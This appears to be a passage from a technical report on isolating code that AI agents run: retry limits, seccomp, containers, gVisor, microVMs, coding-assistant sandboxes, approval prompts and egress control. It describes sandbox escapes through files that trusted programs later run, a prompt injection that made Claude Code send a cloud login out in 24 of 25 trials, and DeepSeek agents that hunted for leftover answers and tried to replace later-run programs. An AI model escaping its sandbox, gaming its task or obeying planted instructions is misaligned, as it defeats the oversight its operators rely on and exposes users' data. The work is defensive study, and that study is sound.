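If the host returns only the word "failed", the model has no information about the cause and may reasonably submit the same code again. A useful error message includes the limit that the code reached and a suggested change. For the three-list comparison, it might read: "The code reached the 5-second time limit. The same code will fail again on this data. Reduce the number of comparisons or process less data. You have one attempt left."

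With that information, the model can choose a better method. If the customers have account numbers, it can index the second and third lists by those numbers and look up each customer from the first list. This takes a few thousand steps and finishes in under a millisecond at the assumed speed.

The error should also distinguish temporary problems from lasting ones. Anthropic uses separate codes for an unavailable tool, too many requests from a customer, invalid parameters, and code that ran too long. Waiting may help with the first two, and the host can wait without calling the model. The other two require different parameters or code.

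It helps if the model knows the limit before it writes the code. The newest version of Anthropic's tool includes the 90-second limit in the description the model receives, so the model can plan to split long calculations into parts. The previous version ran code in the same way but didn't mention the limit. Anthropic doesn't report how many failures this prevents.

The host has to enforce the limit on attempts itself, because a model can keep trying after its prompt says "one attempt left", particularly if untrusted text in the prompt contains instructions to continue. The z-fab library stops after three identical errors from the same tool. This doesn't stop an agent whose errors differ slightly each time, so the host also needs a cap on all attempts. The attempts should share one budget for time and tokens, since otherwise each retry starts with a new one. When the budget runs out, the host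 can stop offering the code tool and have the model tell the user what it finished and which limit it reached.

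## Isolating the program from the machine

Limits on time and memory don't stop a script from reading the host's passwords, so the host also needs a boundary around the code. Boundaries differ mainly in which software handles the code's system calls.

Suppose the script that matches customer lists first opens `customers.csv`. Without a sandbox, Python's `open` function makes a system call to the host's kernel. The kernel finds the file, checks that the user may read it, and returns a number, called a file descriptor, that the script uses to read the file. The user's other files pass the same check, so the script can open those too.

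### A restricted process

The lightest boundary leaves the script as an ordinary process on the host and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, opening the file can then involve three extra checks:

1. The kernel runs the process's seccomp filter, a set of rules that permits or refuses system calls by type. The filter might permit opening files but refuse changes to the kernel itself.
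2. The kernel looks up the file's path in the process's namespace. A namespace is a separate view of something the kernel manages, such as the file system, the network or the list of processes. If the view leaves out the user's home folder, no path leads there.
3. The kernel applies Landlock rules. Landlock lets a process give up access to folders and network ports, for itself and for every program it starts.

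Seccomp can't restrict which files a program can access, as Landlock does, because a seccomp filter receives only the memory address of the file's path. Even if the filter could read the path at that address, the program could change it after the check.

Wang and Zheng (2026) describe Sandlock, a tool that combines seccomp and Landlock and needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces the rules that the developer can fix in advance, and a supervising program decides the rest, such as whether a connection leads to a permitted server. On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, while the container software Docker took about 44 times as long overall. A database ran as fast in Sandlock as without it. Network messages that went through the supervisor were slower, with a short exchange taking 55 microseconds instead of 20.

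Wang's company makes Sandlock. The tool enforced its rules in all ten checks, for example by refusing to read a file outside the permitted folders. These checks show that the rules work as intended, but not that they withstand an attacker.

To escape, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel, which still handles every system call the filter permits, or find a gap in the rules. Common build tools worked once they had access to their temporary folders, but a program that needs a blocked call will fail. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't designed to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

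### A container

A container combines namespaces, a seccomp filter, a control group, and a packaged set of files called an image. Docker normally starts containers with a program called runc.

When the script opens `customers.csv`, the host's kernel still handles the call, but it looks for the file in the container's own file system, which has a private writable layer on top of the image's read-only layers. The host has to copy the file into the container, or share the folder that holds it, before the script can find it.

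To escape a container, an attacker has to defeat the host's kernel or the software that sets up the container. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that Docker blocks only 44 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls by default. Almost all Linux software runs well in a container with this default filter. A developer can block more calls, but *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 of them, so a filter tight enough to remove most of the risk may break the agent's tools.

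### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the script and the host's kernel. The second kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process. As gVisor describes its design, each container also has a Gofer, a helper process that provides access to files. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, explain what happens when a program opens a file:

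1. gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry.
2. If the file is in a file system that the Sentry keeps in memory, the Sentry opens it without outside help.
3. Otherwise the Sentry asks the Gofer, which opens the file on the host, if the rules permit it, and passes back a descriptor.
4. When the script reads the file, the Sentry uses that descriptor to make a read call to the host's kernel.

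An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry gains control of a process that can make few system calls. Anjali and colleagues counted 53 in gVisor's default network configuration. To get further, the attacker needs another flaw, in the host's kernel or the Gofer. In the version that Young and colleagues studied, the Sentry could not open host files itself.

On a 16-core server, opening and closing a file through the Gofer took 518 microseconds, compared with 2.4 in an ordinary Docker container. The difference is negligible for a script that opens one customer list, but a build that opens 100,000 small files would spend about 52 seconds opening and closing them instead of a quarter of a second. Importing Python libraries from the host's files usually took two to four times as long as in Docker, though imports from the Sentry's memory were sometimes faster than in Docker.

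These figures are from 2019, and newer versions of gVisor can avoid some requests to the Gofer. gVisor also has a faster way to intercept system calls, which gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) recommends to anyone still using the slowest of the older methods. gVisor's *Performance Guide* acknowledges that some overhead comes from the design itself, because the Sentry needs memory and every call passes through more software.

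The overheads reported from production are lower than the worst measurements. *Running gVisor in production at scale in Ant* (2021) reports an overhead below 1% for 70% of the applications at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, and below 3% for another 25%. Some applications that Ant's engineers had tuned ran faster under gVisor than under runc. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running in gVisor, estimates that reading files in sequence is 20 to 40% slower and that opening a network connection takes 2 to 5 milliseconds longer. It describes this as acceptable because each reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. That reasoning suits an agent that mostly waits for its model, but is weaker for a coding agent that runs a large test suite after every change.

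Some software can't run in gVisor because the Sentry supports only some of Linux's system calls (237 when Anjali and colleagues counted them). *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) also notes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker.

### A microVM

A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the script's call to open `customers.csv` and finds the file on a virtual disk. If the data is not already in the microVM's memory, the guest kernel requests blocks from that disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, then reads the blocks from the file or device that stores the disk. The host's kernel handles a request for blocks without having to interpret the script's file path.

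Amazon built a monitor called Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on shared machines. Agache and colleagues assume that an attacker may already control the guest kernel. To reach the host, the attacker still needs a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, against more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. It is smaller mostly because it leaves out devices that Lambda doesn't need. Firecracker also runs inside a restricted process, with separate namespaces and a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls, so an attacker who takes over Firecracker is still confined.

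In Amazon's tests, a microVM booted in less than 125 milliseconds, and Firecracker used about 3 MB of memory for each one, not counting the memory used by the guest kernel. Programs that used the disk or network heavily ran badly. The hardware could do over 340,000 small reads a second, but a Firecracker guest could do only about 13,000, and its network throughput was about a third of the host's. Amazon expected to improve both.

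Firecracker can't run Windows and doesn't support graphics processors. It also needs processor features that many rented cloud machines don't offer. Renting a whole physical machine from Amazon avoids this problem, but *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports that prices started at over $4 an hour in January 2025.

MicroVM products also differ in how much ordinary work they support. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five that run coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what a developer might need. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. Some of the gap exists because SmolVM and Microsandbox are mainly for developers who control sandboxes from their own programs.

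### A WebAssembly runtime

A WebAssembly program has no instruction for making a system call. To open `customers.csv`, it has to call a function that the host supplies. That function checks whether the host has granted access to the file's folder and, if so, makes an ordinary system call for the program.

To escape the sandbox, an attacker has to find a bug in the runtime, which translates the program into machine code, or an unsafe function that the host supplies. The products that ran Pyodide on a server had such functions. A successful attacker has all the permissions of the host's process. The host can limit the damage by restricting the runtime's process with seccomp and Landlock.

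Amazon considered a related approach for Lambda, in which a language's runtime separates customers' programs. Agache and colleagues rejected it because customers needed to run any Linux program. They also saw a trade-off between features and resistance to attacks such as Spectre, which infer secrets from a processor's timing. Both objections seem to apply to WebAssembly. Developers have to recompile existing software for it, and software that starts other programs or depends on compiled Linux libraries often won't work without changes.

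### What the boundaries cost

In January 2025, Moore and Zenla compared several boundaries on one eight-core server, including Kata Containers, which puts each container in its own small virtual machine. They averaged five runs. Both work for Edera, whose product was also tested, so the comparisons between the other systems are more useful. The table combines their figures with the earlier ones, and a dash means the study did not report a figure.

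| Measurement | Docker | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create and remove a container, 2019 (Young and colleagues) | 1.01 s | 1.12 s | – | – |
| Boot a minimal virtual machine, 2020 (Agache and colleagues) | – | – | – | under 0.125 s |
| Start a full container, 2025 (Moore and Zenla) | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.91 s | 2.42 s |
| Memory for each sandbox | – | 15 MB (design figure, 2019) | – | 3 MB, without the guest kernel (2020) |
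| Open and close a file, 2019 (Young and colleagues) | 2.4 µs | 518 µs | – | – |

The two start-up times for Firecracker differ by a factor of about 20 because they have different end points. Amazon measured until a stripped-down guest kernel started its first process, while Moore and Zenla measured until a container was running inside the microVM. A developer who reads that microVMs start in an eighth of a second should therefore check what that time includes.

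The differences were larger on real workloads. When Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel, which involves many files and system calls, Edera was 5% slower than Docker but 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. This means gVisor and Kata took at least about 1.6 times as long as Docker. A web server test took nearly 15 times as long in gVisor as in Docker.

Virtual machines don't slow down every system call, though. Starting a copy of a process was faster in Kata and Firecracker than in Docker, probably because the guest kernel can handle that call without involving the host.

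Memory often matters more than speed when a company runs thousands of agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day on roughly 160 machines. One machine has held up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The comparison is rough because the two kinds do different work, but it suggests that the stronger boundary of a microVM substantially reduces how many sandboxes fit on a machine. A machine can hold this many because an agent's sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model. About 90% of the sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested.

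### Are containers strong enough?

People often say that containers are inadequate for code that a model writes, because one flaw in the shared kernel can expose the whole machine. Evidence for this comes from Moore and Zenla, who list seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let code escape from a container. Three were in the Linux kernel, including Dirty Pipe, which let an unprivileged user change read-only files. The other four were in software that sets up containers, so updating the kernel would not have fixed them.

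One of these others, Leaky Vessels, was a mistake in runc that left open a descriptor for a host folder. A malicious container could use the descriptor to reach the host's files. Rashidi confirmed the flaw against the US government's database and points out that agent sandboxes built on runc inherit such weaknesses. Rashidi also reviews a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had planted in containers. An attacker may therefore not need to be an expert, although a planted weakness is easier to find than an unknown flaw in a patched system.

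Agents can also crash a shared kernel by accident. On DeepSeek's platform, one agent searched every file for some text. The search reached a special file containing information about the kernel, and reading it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate test machine but ran them in its own container, which also crashed the kernel. A crash is less serious than a theft, but it interrupts everyone else whose container uses that kernel.

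The opposing evidence is mostly about what an attacker would gain by escaping. If a container runs on a rented virtual machine that holds only one user's project, an attacker who escapes finds little that was not already in the container. An escape is far worse on a laptop that holds years of email and saved logins, even though it also has only one user. To escape, the attacker also has to get malicious code past the model and then exploit an unpatched flaw.

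Configuration matters as much as patching. A tightly configured container doesn't run as the administrator, can write only to its project folder, and has no access to the program that controls other containers. DeepSeek also uses AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files and connections a program can use, even if it has administrator rights inside the sandbox. Huang and colleagues say these controls are not a general defence against kernel bugs.

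Large operators have used containers and virtual machines together. Before Firecracker, Lambda used containers to separate one customer's programs from each other and virtual machines to separate customers. DeepSeek runs most software engineering tasks in containers inside virtual machines, and uses microVMs for security-sensitive work. Whether a container is enough seems to depend on the workload. Containers are inadequate as the only boundary between strangers with valuable data, but a patched and tightly configured container is reasonable for one person's low-value work, especially inside a virtual machine that holds nothing else.

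### Flaws in the stronger boundaries

Moore and Zenla's list of escapes covers only flaws in Linux and container software, so a virtual machine would naturally do well against it. They do mention published attacks on Kata and Firecracker, which exploit operations that the virtual machine forwards to the host's kernel. KVM is part of that kernel, so Firecracker's security depends on the host's Linux as well as on Firecracker's own small code base.

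Anjali and colleagues measured how much of the host's kernel code runs under each type of isolation. They ran tests of the processor, memory, network and file writing for ten minutes each and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines ran. Programs without isolation used 7.8% of the lines, Firecracker 9.6%, containers 11.2% and gVisor 11.3%. So gVisor and Firecracker do not reduce the amount of host code that runs, even though each supplies its own kernel.

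This is a good reason to keep patching the host after moving to a stronger boundary, but it does not make either system less safe than an ordinary process. The measurement includes both code that the sandbox's own software runs and code that an attacker could influence, and both systems permit far fewer types of system call than Docker.

Sandboxes can also leak information without a program escaping. The kernel keeps recently read file data in an area of memory called the page cache so that the next read is faster. If two sandboxes share a file, a program in one may be able to infer what the other has read by timing its own reads. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes such timing leaks across both containers and virtual machines. gVisor sandboxes that start from the same image may be exposed too, since gVisor doesn't necessarily make a private copy of each file.

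Preventing these leaks costs money. Agache and colleagues advise operators not to share files between microVMs and to turn off a processor feature that runs two tasks on one core at once. DeepSeek shares cached copies of common files between microVMs, which reduced peak memory use by 40.2% in its tests. This is sensible when all the sandboxes belong to one company, but a public service should be cautious about doing the same.

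Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never against each other on a shared benchmark, so nobody can yet say precisely how much safer one design is than another.

### Reusing a sandbox

Creating a fresh sandbox for every task is the safest policy, because nothing remains from earlier work. But the user has to wait for the sandbox to start, so many services keep a warm pool of sandboxes that have already started but have not run anyone's code. The average number a pool needs is the rate at which tasks arrive multiplied by the time a sandbox takes to start. If 8 tasks arrive each second and a sandbox starts in 0.125 seconds, the pool needs an average of 1 sandbox. With the 2.42 seconds that Moore and Zenla measured for a full start, it needs about 19.

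A warm sandbox is as clean as a fresh one on first use, but code that runs in it can leave behind files, installed packages, background processes and private data in memory. Lambda reuses a microVM for many requests, but only for the same customer's function, and replaces it within 12 hours. Memory survives between those requests, so a function that adds one to a stored number each time it runs will return 0, 1, 2 and so on.

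During training, DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's logs and files for answers left behind by earlier work, and some tried to replace the program that would run later commands. Ordinary agents may do this less often, because training could reward finding an answer by any route. A malicious script would also have a reason to leave a replacement program behind, since it could affect the next user.

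A snapshot saves a sandbox's disk, and sometimes its memory, so that a service can restore the sandbox later. When a training job stops, DeepSeek pauses its microVMs by saving their memory and shutting them down, then restores them when the next request arrives. Snapshots can also undo damage. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a research system that returns a sandbox to an earlier state in a few milliseconds by saving only what has changed.

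A snapshot preserves whatever the sandbox contained, including secrets and malicious programs. DeepSeek's agents also build environments for other agents. DeepSeek removes leftover data before saving an environment and uses separate accounts for building and using it. Sandboxes started from the same memory snapshot all begin with the same passwords and keys in memory. An operator should therefore take a shared snapshot before adding any secrets or running untrusted code, and restore a user's own snapshot only for that user.

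### Services that provide sandboxes

Companies that already run Kubernetes can use its *Agent Sandbox* project, which gives developers a standard way to create a sandbox, run commands in it and remove it. Sandboxes can be started in advance and kept in a warm pool until they are needed. Agent Sandbox relies on other software for isolation and supports several options, including gVisor and Kata Containers. An administrator has to choose one, so two companies that both use Agent Sandbox may have quite different protection.

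Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, a Microsoft service in public preview, runs each sandbox in its own microVM. According to InfoQ's *Run Untrusted AI Agent Code Safely with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*, a sandbox starts from a standard container image in less than a second, using a warm pool. The service can save a sandbox's memory and disk, stop charging while it is idle, and restore it later. Microsoft uses the same infrastructure for GitHub Copilot's cloud sandboxes. InfoQ's account relies on Microsoft's announcement and includes no independent tests.

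Competitors differ mostly in how long a sandbox lasts. E2B runs Firecracker microVMs and advertises starts in under 200 milliseconds. In January 2026, Fly.io launched Sprites, which keeps each sandbox's files by default. Fly.io argues that rebuilding them wastes time.

*Tide* (2026) explains that hosted agent platforms typically give each agent its own microVM because customers share the machines. The program that runs the agent's loop is often in the same microVM as the code the model writes. The microVM protects the provider and other customers, but no strong boundary separates the code from the agent's own files.

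### Choosing a boundary

The choice of isolation method depends on who shares the machine, what an escape would expose, and what the code needs to do. The recommendations in the table assume that the administrator installs security updates promptly and gives each sandbox only the files it needs.

| Users | Data at risk | Workload | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Easily replaced | Many short commands | A restricted process |
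| One | Ordinary project files | Builds and tests with existing tools | A tightly configured container |
| One | Valuable files or logins on the same machine | Code from strangers | A microVM, or a container on a separate machine |
| Colleagues | Ordinary business data | Builds and tests | Containers, in a separate virtual machine for each team |
| Many customers | Low value | Calculations that open few files | gVisor or a microVM |
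| Many customers | Confidential | Any Linux program | A microVM for each customer, never reused for another |
| Any number | Any | Small functions that developers can compile for WebAssembly | WebAssembly in a restricted process, with a separate process for each customer |
| Any number | Any | Windows, Android or demanding graphics | A full virtual machine |

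## Coding assistants on a user's own computer

A hosted service can give each customer an empty microVM and delete it afterwards, but a coding assistant on a developer's laptop has to work among the developer's own files. If a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks the assistant why the tests fail, the assistant needs to read and edit the source code, install the project's dependencies, and run the tests. If the developer also wants the assistant to publish the fix, it needs a login.

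According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, code that Claude runs in claude.ai chat stays in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear when the session ends. The code can't harm the user's machine, but it also can't work on the files stored there. Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, runs on the user's computer with access to files, the command line and the network, because it would be of little use without them.

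Other programs on a laptop also read settings from the project's folder, including the code editor and Git, the tool that most developers use to record a project's history. Some of these settings name a program to start. If the assistant changes one, the editor or Git may later start the named program outside the sandbox.

### How the assistants confine commands

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as it stood in July 2026. Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Claude Code each include a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Pi, an open-source agent with deliberately few features, has none. The table combines these findings with Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code.

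| Assistant | Date checked | Sandbox | Where commands can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21 October 2026 | Off until the user turns it on | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds | No domains permitted at first; new ones need approval |
| Codex CLI | July 2026 | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | On Linux, only folders marked as writable | On Linux, a separate network namespace; rules can name permitted hosts |
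| Gemini CLI | July 2026 | Built in for several systems | Folders named in a policy for each approval mode | Hosts named in the same policy |
| Pi | July 2026 | None | Anywhere the user can write | Anything the user can reach |

On Linux, Codex makes the whole file system read-only and then makes chosen folders writable. It also checks commands against rules written in Starlark, which can allow a command, forbid it or require approval. A rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match. Codex tests the rule against these examples when loading it, so the author can find mistakes before the rule is used.

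Gemini CLI's restrictions depend on which of four approval modes is active. In the first, the model can only read and propose a plan. In the mode named "default", the user must approve each tool call. A third mode approves file edits automatically but still requires the user's approval for shell commands. The fourth, YOLO, approves everything and is meant for automated scripts.

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but not to Claude's tools for reading and editing files, tools the user has connected, or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. So if a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, Claude's file-reading tool may still read it. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain passwords and keys.

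The sandbox can also be absent without the user noticing. On Windows it works only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem, and if a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Administrators can switch off both fallbacks, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Because its source code is closed, *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) left it out of a comparison of 13 open-source agents. Outside tests published in July 2026 showed that Cursor's sandbox let the agent write in the project and used file-path rules to protect some files, while the editor's own extensions ran outside the sandbox.

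Pi's built-in tools run with all the user's permissions. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The history of in-process sandboxes supports this argument, but it doesn't apply to a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Pi asks whether the user trusts a project before it loads the project's extensions and settings. A user who wants isolation can add it as an extension, for example with the sandbox that Anthropic published for Claude Code.

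### Approval prompts

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. This was a reasonable start for a product aimed at developers, who can usually read a shell command and judge what it will do.

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these permission prompts. It believes that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, which it calls approval fatigue. The percentage doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better test would mix harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users rejected, but Anthropic reports no such test.

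Its other, more informative usage data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to stop checking each step and watch the general direction of the work instead. That may be sensible with one agent, but it gets harder as commands become more complicated or several agents run at once.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because a command that can't do much harm doesn't need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, first reported a reduction of 84%, based on "internal usage", but gives no sample size, period or method. A large reduction is plausible, since builds and tests make up much of a coding agent's work and can mostly run inside the sandbox. But the figure doesn't measure accidents or attacks, and Anthropic's employees may not work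 the way its customers do.

Anthropic has since reduced permission prompts further with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team customers. By 24 November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, new sessions in a terminal or the editor VS Code normally started in this mode. Claude Code removes the contents of files and web pages from what it sends to the classifier, so instructions hidden in them can't reach the classifier directly.

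A new installation of Claude Code has its sandbox off and depends mostly on a model's judgement. According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for, so about 17% would still run. Turning on the sandbox as well is more cautious, because it limits the damage when the classifier makes a mistake.

Neither a sandbox nor a classifier can replace the user entirely, because some decisions depend on things only the user knows. The files don't show whether the user still wants yesterday's unsaved experiment, or whether the team has agreed to release a new version today. A sandbox that gives the agent the user's access won't stop it from deleting the experiment or publishing the release.

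By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion from cloud storage and force pushes, which overwrite a team's shared history. A user can lift some blocks by naming the action and its target. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. If Claude tries to delete the user's home folder in a terminal session, Claude Code asks the user first. In auto mode, it refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about actions.

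People can also approve something harmful because an attacker has deceived them. In a test inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary task, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included sending the user's cloud login to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Asking the employee for approval might not have helped, since the employee already believed the task was legitimate. Limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the transfer whatever the employee believed.

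The evidence favours asking users for approval seldom, and mostly for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. The prompt must also show what the user is agreeing to, which Claude for Excel's prompt for inserting formulas failed to do. Claude Code users can also agree to more than they intend. A rule that always allows a certain command also lets Claude retry that command outside the sandbox without asking, though the user may have meant only to avoid repeated questions about a harmless task.

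### Files that other programs trust

An attacker can use a project to exploit an assistant before the user has approved anything. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a downloaded project's settings defined a hook. Claude Code read those settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook could run without consent. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

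The same kind of file can carry an attack in the other direction, from an agent inside a sandbox to a program outside. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings from the security firm Pillar, covering Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor for agents. Typically, the agent changed only files that its sandbox allowed it to change, but a trusted program outside the sandbox later read one of those files and acted on it with the user's permissions.

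| Product | How the boundary failed | Outcome by 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its Python extension ran a program that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules about file paths missed some Git settings, and the Git extension acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project caused commands to run outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had defined | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
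| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox permitted everything that its rules did not forbid | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Codex CLI | An allow-list trusted a command by name and ignored its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A Docker service on the same machine carried out the agent's requests with greater permissions | Fixed, according to one advisory for all three |

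In four of the findings, three in Cursor and one in Antigravity, the agent clearly only had to write something that a trusted component would later use. Cohen and colleagues say this of almost every case, which is a little too broad. Antigravity's macOS rules were a blocklist with gaps, so that flaw was in the sandbox itself. The Docker finding involved a request to a powerful service, and the Codex finding involved an allow-list whose entries permitted too much.

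No vendor rejected a finding outright. Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their priority, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project with hidden instructions. Cohen and colleagues list no repair for either. Google is right that the attack needs the user's help, but developers open other people's projects all the time, and the agent reads them on the developer's behalf. The Docker finding is listed as "fixed", but its status is not entirely clear because a single advisory covers three products from three companies.

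Pillar, like PromptArmor, sells monitoring software, so its findings call for the same caution. The vendors' patches and a bounty for the Codex flaw suggest that the flaws were real, but they are not evidence that criminals have used them.

### Protecting files that start programs

An agent that can write a file has some influence over every program that reads it. If one of those programs will run a command named in the file, letting the agent write the file is close to letting it run the command outside the sandbox. The usual rule, that an agent may write anywhere in the project and nowhere else, is therefore too simple. Most of the project can stay writable, but files that configure or start other programs need more protection.

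Cohen and colleagues recommend treating such files as sensitive and requiring explicit approval when an agent creates or changes one. An approval prompt works well here because most coding tasks don't touch these files, so the prompt would be rare. A developer can also judge whether fixing a test should involve changing what the editor runs.

Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from writing to Anthropic's list of protected files, even inside the project. The list includes Claude Code's own settings, Git hooks and settings, editor settings, and files that run when a command line starts. Users can't exempt a single file; they can only turn off file isolation altogether. The restriction also blocks some legitimate work. For example, Git may be unable to switch to another version of the project if that would replace a protected file.

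A list of protected files is still a blocklist, so it can miss a file that some program acts on. Cursor's path rules failed this way because Git can keep its settings somewhere the rules didn't cover.

Developers of editors and extensions can reduce the need for a complete list of file names by changing the programs that read the files. A helper program could run under the same restrictions as the agent. An editor could stop running programs that it automatically finds in a project. It could also record whether a file came from the user, the agent or the downloaded project, and ask before acting on one that the agent wrote. Cohen and colleagues also recommend these measures, but many separate companies and volunteers would have to adopt them.

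The source code can't go on the list, because writing it is the assistant's job. If hidden instructions lead the assistant to put harmful code in a test, that code will run with the developer's permissions when the developer next runs the tests outside the sandbox. The safest routine is to run the tests inside the sandbox and to read the changes before running the project anywhere else.

### A microVM on a Mac

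A developer can also run the entire assistant inside a sandbox, so that its file tools and hooks have the same limits as its commands. *SideKernel*, the microVM sandbox for Macs published in October 2026, aims to make this convenient enough for daily use.

Before building the tool, its developer ran an informal survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of the agent users, 26 used an isolation environment such as a virtual machine, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one, including 21 who had never considered it. A third of the agent users worked in security, so the share who use isolation is probably lower among developers in general. Current and former users of isolation complained most often about setting everything up again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the sandbox.

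*SideKernel* tries to remove those obstacles:

1. The developer types one command in the project's folder. SideKernel starts a fresh microVM, shares that folder with it and opens Claude Code inside.
2. If Claude needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, it makes a request, and the user approves or refuses it outside the microVM.
3. A separate program on the Mac adds the user's login to Claude's requests, so the login normally stays out of the microVM.
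4. When the work is done, the developer can save installed packages and settings for later microVMs.

Some of this convenience weakens security. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder. SideKernel automatically makes any network service that starts in the microVM available on the Mac, which helps with testing a website but could expose the host to a malicious service. The user can block all internet access except the connection to Claude's service, but can't allow only selected sites.

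SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes tied overall in the feature tests. SideKernel passed 8 of the 9 file-sharing tests, and Docker Sandboxes passed 6. Docker Sandboxes passed all 5 networking tests, while SideKernel passed 3, failing the tests for limiting connections to named sites and showing which sites the sandbox had contacted. Each of those two tests was worth one point, the same as pasting an image into the sandbox, but they probably matter more to a developer who is mainly worried about data theft.

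The tests checked whether each feature existed but did not include attempts to escape the microVM. SideKernel's developer wrote and ran the tests, although fixed pass criteria limited the room for bias. The evaluation includes no measurements of speed or memory, and nobody has carried out a formal security review. SideKernel supports only Claude Code, and because the microVM runs Linux, a developer can't use it to test an ordinary Mac application.

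Anthropic ran into other problems with Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for general office work. Its users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine that could access only the folders the user shared. If the virtual machine failed at startup, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now help the user diagnose the fault. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

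A microVM also does not solve the problem of trusted files. Anthropic warns that an agent in any container or virtual machine can still modify the project's code if the project is shared with write access. If the developer keeps an ordinary editor open on the Mac, the editor can act on a file that the agent changed from inside the microVM. The developer can avoid this by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and reviewing its changes before bringing them back.

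## Network access, credentials and file transfer

A separate copy of a project keeps an agent's changes away from the developer's editor, but it doesn't keep the project's contents secret. Code in a well-isolated microVM can read every file the user put there, and if it has a network connection, it can send those files to anyone. Tuttle (2026) writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article for the hosting company Vercel, that isolating a process doesn't contain its consequences unless the sandbox also controls egress, the network traffic that leaves it.

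Suppose the finance manager wants the growth comparison to use the latest industry figures, which the company buys from an online data service. The assistant writes a Python script and runs it in a hosted microVM, where it produces a chart and a table. The script needs the company's revenue, a connection to the service, and a key (a secret string that gives a program access to an account). If hidden text in an imported sheet influences the script, the attacker doesn't have to break the microVM to steal the confidential figures, because the script already has them and a connection.

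### How data can leave

| Channel | How it can carry private data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | In the address or the body of a request | Permit only named destinations |
| Name lookups | In the name that the program asks about | Answer lookups only for permitted names |
| Package downloads | In the request for a package, or through a package service that forwards requests | Install packages before private data arrives, then close the connection |
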